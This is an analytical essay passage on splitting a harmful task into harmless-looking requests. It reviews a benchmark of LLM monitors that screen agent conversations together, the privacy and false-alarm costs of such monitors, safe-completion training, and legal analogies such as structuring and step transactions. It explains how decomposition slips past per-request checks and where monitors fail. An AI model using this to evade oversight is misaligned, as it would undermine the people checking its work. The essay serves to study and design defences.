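The fourth premise takes for granted that somebody can work out which parts the task needs, notice when an answer is wrong and make the answers fit together. A person who can do all that may be nearly able to do the task without help, so splitting the request would hide its purpose but add little to the danger. This is probably the best objection to the claim as a general worry about unskilled people. It isn't decisive, since putting finished parts together can take far less skill than making them, as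 with flat-pack furniture. The amount of skill still needed varies by task, and the argument gives no way to estimate it.

Each of these objections reduces the number of cases the argument covers, but none refutes it. The argument applies best when a user who understands a task splits it into ordinary parts, on a service that doesn't keep track of past requests.

### Reading requests together

Pramod and colleagues tested how well joint screening works. Their benchmark, published in October 2026, contains about 6,200 simulated conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. It includes 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless tasks for comparison. In some versions, they mixed unrelated harmless requests with the harmful ones.

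A monitor is a second system that reads a conversation and raises an alarm if it looks harmful. Here, the monitors were language models that gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations, then counted how many harmful ones it flagged. They also checked whether each alarm was on time, meaning after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that achieved the user's goal. The table shows results for split tasks, with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor.

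| What the monitor judged | Harmful conversations flagged | Flagged on time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, without the history | 78% | 33% |
| The agent's current action, with the history | 94% | 43% |
| All the tasks taken together, with the history | 96% | 17% |
| Passages that a first step had quoted from the history | 93% | 50% |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because both monitors judged what the agent was doing but only the second could read the history. With the history, the monitor missed 6% of harmful conversations instead of 22%.

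The 78% in the first row shows that many of these tasks weren't well hidden. If every part had looked innocent, a monitor reading one message at a time would have flagged harmful conversations about as often as harmless ones, but it did far better. The benchmark therefore shows that joint screening helps, but not how much it helps when all four premises hold.

Timing was a weakness for every monitor. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Of the 21 early alarms that the researchers examined, only one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation, so most had some basis. Pramod and colleagues object to very early alarms because they disrupt the agent's work. The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best threshold using the same conversations they scored. Fixing the threshold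 in advance lowered Gemma's on-time rate by about 12 percentage points on average.

Monitors also raised alarms in a set of conversations where the agent refused at the point when it would otherwise have started to do harm. Most of the models that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. A company that wanted to detect users with harmful purposes, as well as agents that helped them, might disagree.

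One model wrote the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, so real conversations may look different. Nobody in these tests adapted to the monitor, which matters more for the concealment claim. Pramod and colleagues say that good scores don't establish how well a monitor would do against someone trying to defeat it.

### How many alarms would be right

About half of the benchmark's original split tasks are harmful. In ordinary use the share is tiny, so an alarm is more likely to be false. Suppose a service has a million conversation histories, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of the harmful ones and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest, a much lower rate than the benchmark allowed.

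| | Harmful histories | Harmless histories |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

The monitor raises 10,089 alarms, of which 90 (0.9%) are right. The rest flag people who have done nothing wrong. If it flagged 10% of harmless histories, the benchmark's limit, only about one alarm in a thousand would be right, even with 96% detection. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could flag no more than about one harmless history in 11,000.

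This looks much worse than the earlier example, in which 10 of the 11 people the service found had a harmful purpose. That service was set up in advance to look for A, B and C together, and it recognised each one perfectly. A general monitor has to detect dangerous combinations that nobody has listed, and it mistakes some ordinary ones for dangerous ones.

Having a second monitor review the 10,089 flagged histories would help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones would remain, so about 45% would be correct. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because both monitors could flag a novelist researching a poisoning, for example, for the same reasons.

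Whether 0.9% is acceptable depends on what the service does about an alarm. Closing 9,999 honest people's accounts to stop 90 others would be hard to defend. Asking people what they are doing does much less harm, but the dishonest ones can lie. In the folder example, the agent could archive the files until somebody had reviewed the case. This would preserve the invoices and barely inconvenience the tidy manager, so it makes sense even if nearly every alarm is false.

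### What joint screening costs in privacy

To screen requests together, a service has to store them and link them to each other. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and this surveillance falls mostly on innocent users, who are the majority.

Joint screening works because a history of requests can reveal a purpose that the individual requests don't. But people have many private purposes that aren't harmful. Someone might ask an assistant for a clinic's opening hours, a bus timetable, and then a way to take a day off without giving a reason. Each request reveals little about the person, but together they suggest a medical appointment that the person doesn't want an employer to know about. A monitor that is good at finding hidden harmful purposes will tend to be good at finding private, harmless ones too.

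A company can limit the damage by deleting histories after a few weeks, by screening requests together only when the subject is dangerous, or by letting staff read a history only after an alarm. The first two also limit what the monitor can detect. The third protects most people from human readers, but at the error rates above, staff would still read the histories of 9,999 innocent people for every million users.

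Collecting more histories doesn't guarantee success either. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved that joint screening can reliably protect a service without overburdening honest users only if the service has trustworthy evidence about which requests belong together.

### Judging the answer instead of the purpose

If purposes are so hard to establish, a service might do better to consider what its answer would enable, whoever received it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 on this principle. Earlier models had learned to comply or refuse based on a request's apparent intent, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 fully answered one technical question but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious terms.

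A model trained on safe completions can give one of three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions fully, gives general guidance without working details when the details could be dangerous, and refuses when it can't safely help at all, suggesting alternatives where possible. During training, each response earns a reward:

r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the response is and s is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. The scores in this example are invented. For a question with both honest and dangerous uses, a complete answer might be perfectly helpful but clearly unsafe, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, and scores perhaps 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. General guidance that refers the user to a qualified professional might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model learns to give that.

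To test the method, the researchers trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, a less controlled comparison because the two differ in many other ways. In each comparison, people judged 2,000 pairs of answers to questions related to illegal behaviour.

| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
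| Matched model trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Mistakes also became less serious. On questions about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or severe harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. All four models are now well over a year old, but the reward doesn't depend on a particular model.

The method suits a split request in which one part is dangerous in itself, because the model will withhold the dangerous detail even if the person asking seems innocent. It does little about the case described by the four premises, because judging answers still screens one request at a time, though with a better test. The reward depends on a single prompt and the final answer to it, so if A, B and C are each harmless, a full answer to each gets the highest safety score.

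This approach also limits honest people, since a professional with a good reason to want the details gets the same general guidance as everyone else. OpenAI still considers intent to some extent. If a user states a wish to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information it would give anyone else. A user who admits to a harmful purpose therefore gets less help than one who doesn't mention it, which seems unavoidable.

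Agents need a version of this principle for actions. An agent can't make a deletion safer by leaving out the working details, as it could with a written answer, but it can often choose a step that does little harm whatever the user's purpose, such as archiving the file.

### How the law joins separate acts

Courts and regulators have dealt for decades with acts split up to hide their purpose. American banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in one business day. Some people split their deposits to avoid these reports, and Congress banned this practice, known as structuring, in 1986. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a section of the U.S. Code, forbids structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or the structuring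 is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

The ban covers deposits of any size, on one day or several, at one bank or many, if their purpose is to keep a bank from filing a report. A café owner who deposits $9,000 every Friday because that is what the café earns has done nothing wrong, but would be committing a crime if he made the same deposits to avoid the report.

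A bank therefore faces much the same problem as a monitor. According to guidance from FinCEN (2025), the Treasury's financial crime bureau, a series of deposits near $10,000 isn't enough by itself to require a suspicious activity report. The bank must file one if the deposits total at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to avoid the reporting rules.

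Investigators who rely on the pattern can end up pursuing the wrong people. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), from the Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that the Internal Revenue Service had used the law mainly against people and businesses whose income was legal. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* puts the share at 91% of the 278 sampled investigations in which the source of the money could be determined. These weren't all false alarms, because structuring is illegal even with honestly earned money. But the seizures were meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and by that standard the investigators mostly caught the wrong people. In September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds and giving weight to how long a bank has known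 a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Joint screening could also count a longer history in the customer's favour.

Tax law has tests for deciding when several steps are really one. In a passage quoted in The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine*, the US Tax Court describes a taxpayer who wants to get from A to D and makes unnecessary stops at B and C to pay less tax. Under the step transaction doctrine, a court can ignore the stops and tax the direct route. A federal appeals court ruling, the Tenth Circuit's *True v. United States* (1999), sets out three tests, any one of which is enough:

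| Test | A court joins the steps if |
|---|---|
| End result | the taxpayer intended from the start to reach a particular result through them |
| Interdependence | the steps would have been pointless without the rest of the series |
| Binding commitment | the taxpayer was already obliged to take the later steps when taking the first |

Courts seldom use the third test, which suits steps spread over several years. The ruling applied the other two tests to two series of transactions involving the True family's businesses and reached a different result for each.

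In the first series, the family wanted more land for its ranching partnership. One of the family's oil companies bought the land and traded it to another for oil and gas leases. The second company distributed the land to its partners, all family members, who put it into the ranching partnership. This route produced tax deductions that a direct purchase wouldn't have. The court treated the steps as one transaction because the family admitted that it had always meant the land for the ranch, and because neither oil company had any other apparent reason to acquire ranchland. The family also had a financial reason for the route, but the court held that a business purpose doesn't by itself keep steps separate.

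In the second series, two family companies acquired oil and gas leases and assigned them to the family's oil producers. The government called this a disguised direct purchase too. But lease brokers normally buy leases and pass them on, and according to testimony, the family didn't know at the time of purchase which company would get each lease. The court sent the question back for trial.

The interdependence test is more useful for screening requests because it relies less on private intent. A monitor could check whether each request makes sense for this user without the others. The ranchland purchase fails this check, as a badly hidden request would. The leases are like the case in the concealment argument where every part has an ordinary explanation, and the court couldn't decide about them from the steps alone.

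Judges have also had trouble stating these tests consistently. Sancilio (2016), in *Clarifying (or Is It Codifying?) the "Notably Abstruse"*, complains that the step transaction doctrine and a related one have produced "vague, overlapping, and conflicting formulations". But unlike a monitor, judges know who took each step, can question witnesses under oath, and usually rule years later, when the whole series is on record. If they find that the steps were one transaction, they can recalculate the tax. A monitor may have to decide about the first few deletions before the rest of the commands exist, and if it waits for them all, the invoices may already be gone.
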